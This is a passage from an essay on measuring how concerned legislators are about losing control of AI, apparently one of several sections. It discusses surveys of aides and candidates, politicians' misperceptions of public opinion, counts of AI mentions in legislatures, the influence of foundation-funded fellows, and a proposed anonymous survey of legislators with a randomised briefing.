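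Aides presumably know their own members better than they know half a million strangers. But if they also read their own opinions into their members, an aide who worries about AI will tend to describe her boss as concerned. Aides can also underestimate a member's concern. For a year, Ruth Calder believed in the danger but told almost nobody. An aide answering for her then would have seen her work on hospitals and flood insurance and ticked "not important".

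Researchers can reduce the chance that someone else answers a survey meant for a politician. Broockman and Skovron (2017) surveyed candidates for state legislatures for *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*. Their online questionnaire shut down if the person didn't report being a candidate. When they had a choice of addresses, they wrote to the one most likely to be the candidate's home or personal email.

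### Vague questions and unfamiliar subjects

The more worries a question about AI covers, the more its answers overstate concern about loss of control, though a question worded too narrowly can understate it.

One remedy is to ask respondents afterwards how they understood the question. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues interviewed 18 of the aides they had surveyed the following year, partly to check that the aides had taken "constituency" to mean everyone in the district and not just the member's supporters. All 18 had understood it as intended. IST could do the same with the phrase "outside human control".

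Clear wording in a survey doesn't help much if the subject is new to the person answering. Someone who has never thought about loss of control may still give a probability because the form has a space for one. That answer might be 5 percent or 50 percent, and it could change the next week. This error has no predictable direction, but it makes results depend heavily on the wording and on recent news.

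Political professionals can badly misjudge public opinion, even on familiar subjects. When congressional aides were surveyed about five policies, their estimates of their constituents' support ran from 0 to 100 percent. Actual support for one of the policies, regulating carbon dioxide, ranged from 50 to 82 percent across districts and states. Congress had considered all five within about a year of the survey, and over 80 percent of the aides said constituents' opinions or messages were extremely or very important to the advice they gave. Aides' guesses about how likely people are to lose control of AI deserve at least as much caution.

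### What politicians think their voters want

Legislators who believe in the danger may do nothing in public because they think their voters don't care. Research on other issues suggests they could easily be wrong about that.

Broockman and Skovron collected 3,765 surveys from politicians in 2012 and 2014. Their main survey, in 2014, reached 1,803 candidates for state legislatures, 685 of whom already held office, with a response rate of 20.8 percent. Each candidate estimated the percentage of people in their district who would agree with each of several policy statements. The researchers had taken the wording almost exactly from a public survey of 56,200 people, so they could compare the estimates with constituents' answers.

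The candidates thought that 48 percent of their constituents supported background checks for all gun sales, when about 84 percent did. They were closer on same-sex marriage, guessing 50 percent support when the actual figure was 57 percent. On all seven issues, they overestimated how conservative their districts were.

Broockman and Skovron suspect that the error arose because politicians judge their districts partly by the people who contact them. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39 percent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office to express an opinion. The explanation is plausible, but they present the evidence for it as suggestive. If they are right, the error could change direction when a different group of voters starts writing to politicians.

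The same kind of mistake appears in foreign policy. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,852 foreign policy elites with 13,687 members of the public in seven pairs of surveys between 2004 and 2024. The elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was.

Letters and emails could lead legislators to overestimate or underestimate their constituents' concern about AI. An MP who has never had a letter about superintelligence may assume that her constituents aren't worried, while one whose inbox is full of emails organised by ControlAI may assume that they all are. Nobody appears to have asked legislators to estimate how many of their constituents fear losing control of AI, so we can't tell which mistake is more common.

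It is also unclear how much correcting politicians' misperceptions would change their votes or views. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents, or a single poll, changed how legislators voted. But Adam Thal, whom the Niskanen Center interviewed, found that politicians overestimate how many of their constituents are struggling financially and that correcting them doesn't change their views.

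Polls of the public are a poor substitute for polls of politicians, even though the two groups' opinions are related. Kertzer also compared foreign policy leaders with the American public on 1,504 matched questions from 1975 to 2018. Guntermann and Lenz report that the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after Kertzer adjusted for differences such as education. A high correlation means that what is popular with one group tends to be popular with the other, but the levels can still differ. If leaders were 30 points less worried than the public about every threat, the correlation could still be perfect.

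### What word counts can show

No one appears to have published a count of how often members of Parliament or Congress mention loss of control or superintelligence in Hansard or the Congressional Record. The best-known count of political talk about AI is in the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University. Its 2025 edition reported that mentions of AI in legislative proceedings rose 21.3 percent in a year across 75 countries, and had grown ninefold since 2016.

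That is good evidence that legislators are talking about AI more. But the Index counts a speech about chatbots in classrooms the same way as a speech about AI escaping its developers. It doesn't show whether speakers were worried or enthusiastic, or whether a thousand mentions came from a thousand members or from fifty.

Searching for narrower terms would help only partly. A search for "superintelligence" would pick up enthusiasts such as Ritchie Torres but miss Eli Crane, whose question about our destruction used none of the usual terms. A search for "loss of control" would also return speeches about borders and public spending. In Britain, the two Lords debates of January 2026 would probably dominate the count for that month, even though only 20 peers besides the ministers spoke in them.

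A more useful count would require someone to read each passage. They could record how many different members treated losing control of AI as a real possibility, and whether a witness or a colleague had raised it first. Comparing the share of members who did so with the same chamber's share a year earlier would show whether the events of July 2026 had a lasting effect, although the count would still measure only members' attention to the subject.

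### Whether funded aides inflate interest

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was helping to pay for AI policy staff in Washington. It did so through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the network was steering policymakers towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing. If they are right, some of the apparent interest in Congress could reflect the foundation's priorities rather than lawmakers' own.

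Horizon says it doesn't take policy positions or direct what its fellows work on, and that the offices decide whom to host. A fellow would also find it hard to get a member with no interest in AI to introduce a bill.

Aides can influence members. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues cite research which found that members who exchange senior staff more often behave more alike than otherwise expected. But that research was about senior staff, and fellows are usually temporary and often junior. Even 30 fellows would be only about one in 400 congressional aides, although they would matter more if most of them worked in the few offices that write AI bills.

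The charge that fellows distort the evidence is strongest for evidence of attention. A fellow can draft a question about rogue AI for a member who reads it out and forgets it, and the question will appear under the member's name in the transcript. Fellows could also distort a survey of aides. If 100 aides answered a questionnaire about AI and ten of them were fellows hired to work on AI, those fellows would make up a tenth of the sample, even though they are a tiny fraction of all staff.

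The charge is much weaker when a member sponsors a bill against the wishes of a president from their own party, as Moran did, because members have to defend such decisions themselves. If a fellow persuades a member that the danger is real and the member acts on it, the interest is genuine, whoever paid the fellow's salary. Whether a foundation should have that much access is a separate question about who influences Congress, and it also applies to companies, which have far more lobbyists.

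Researchers could test the charge by comparing each office before a fellow arrives, during the fellowship and a year after it ends. If the member stops mentioning loss of control after the fellow leaves, the critics are probably right about that office.

### A better survey

A university could get much better evidence by surveying legislators directly and anonymously every year. It would invite all 650 MPs and, in a separate survey, all 535 voting members of Congress. The invitation should describe a survey about emerging national issues and not mention AI, so that legislators who care about AI are no more likely than others to open it. It should come by post as well as email, since politicians get a lot of email from strangers. *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites* (Vis and Stolwijk, 2020) gives typical response rates by country, survey method and type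 of elite, which would help the researchers plan.

The questionnaire would first ask members to choose their top three concerns from a list of about a dozen in random order, including housing, immigration, misuse of AI and people losing control of AI. Asking this before anything else about AI would keep the later questions from inflating its rank. The questionnaire would then ask the other questions that surveys of national legislators seem to have left out, on awareness, likelihood and voting. These would be worded neutrally and include "I don't know" as an option.

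The survey could also include a two-page briefing, with the best case for taking loss of control seriously on one page and the best case against on the other. The researchers would randomly choose half the members to read it before answering the questions about likelihood and voting, and the other half would read it afterwards. Any difference between the two groups' answers beyond chance would be the effect of the briefing. This would show how members respond when they have heard both sides, which ControlAI's conversion rate can't.

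Guntermann and Lenz's findings suggest adding a factual question about the briefing, because otherwise finding no effect might only mean that nobody had read the briefing. The researchers should also ask the same people the main questions again three months later, to see whether any effect lasted.

The main limitation is sample size. If 100 members took part, with 50 in each half, the standard error of a difference near 50 percent would be √(0.25 ÷ 50 + 0.25 ÷ 50), or 10 percentage points. At the usual significance threshold, the briefing would have to change the answer by about 28 points for the survey to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With 200 members, the change would still have to be about 20 points. A single survey could reliably detect only a large effect, and the researchers would need to combine results from several years or both legislatures to find a smaller one.

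A low response rate would remain a problem for the headline percentages. The researchers could reduce this problem by keeping the questionnaire to ten minutes and by telephoning a random sample of members who hadn't replied to ask only the ranking question. If those members ranked AI control much lower than those who had replied, readers would know roughly how far to discount the main result.
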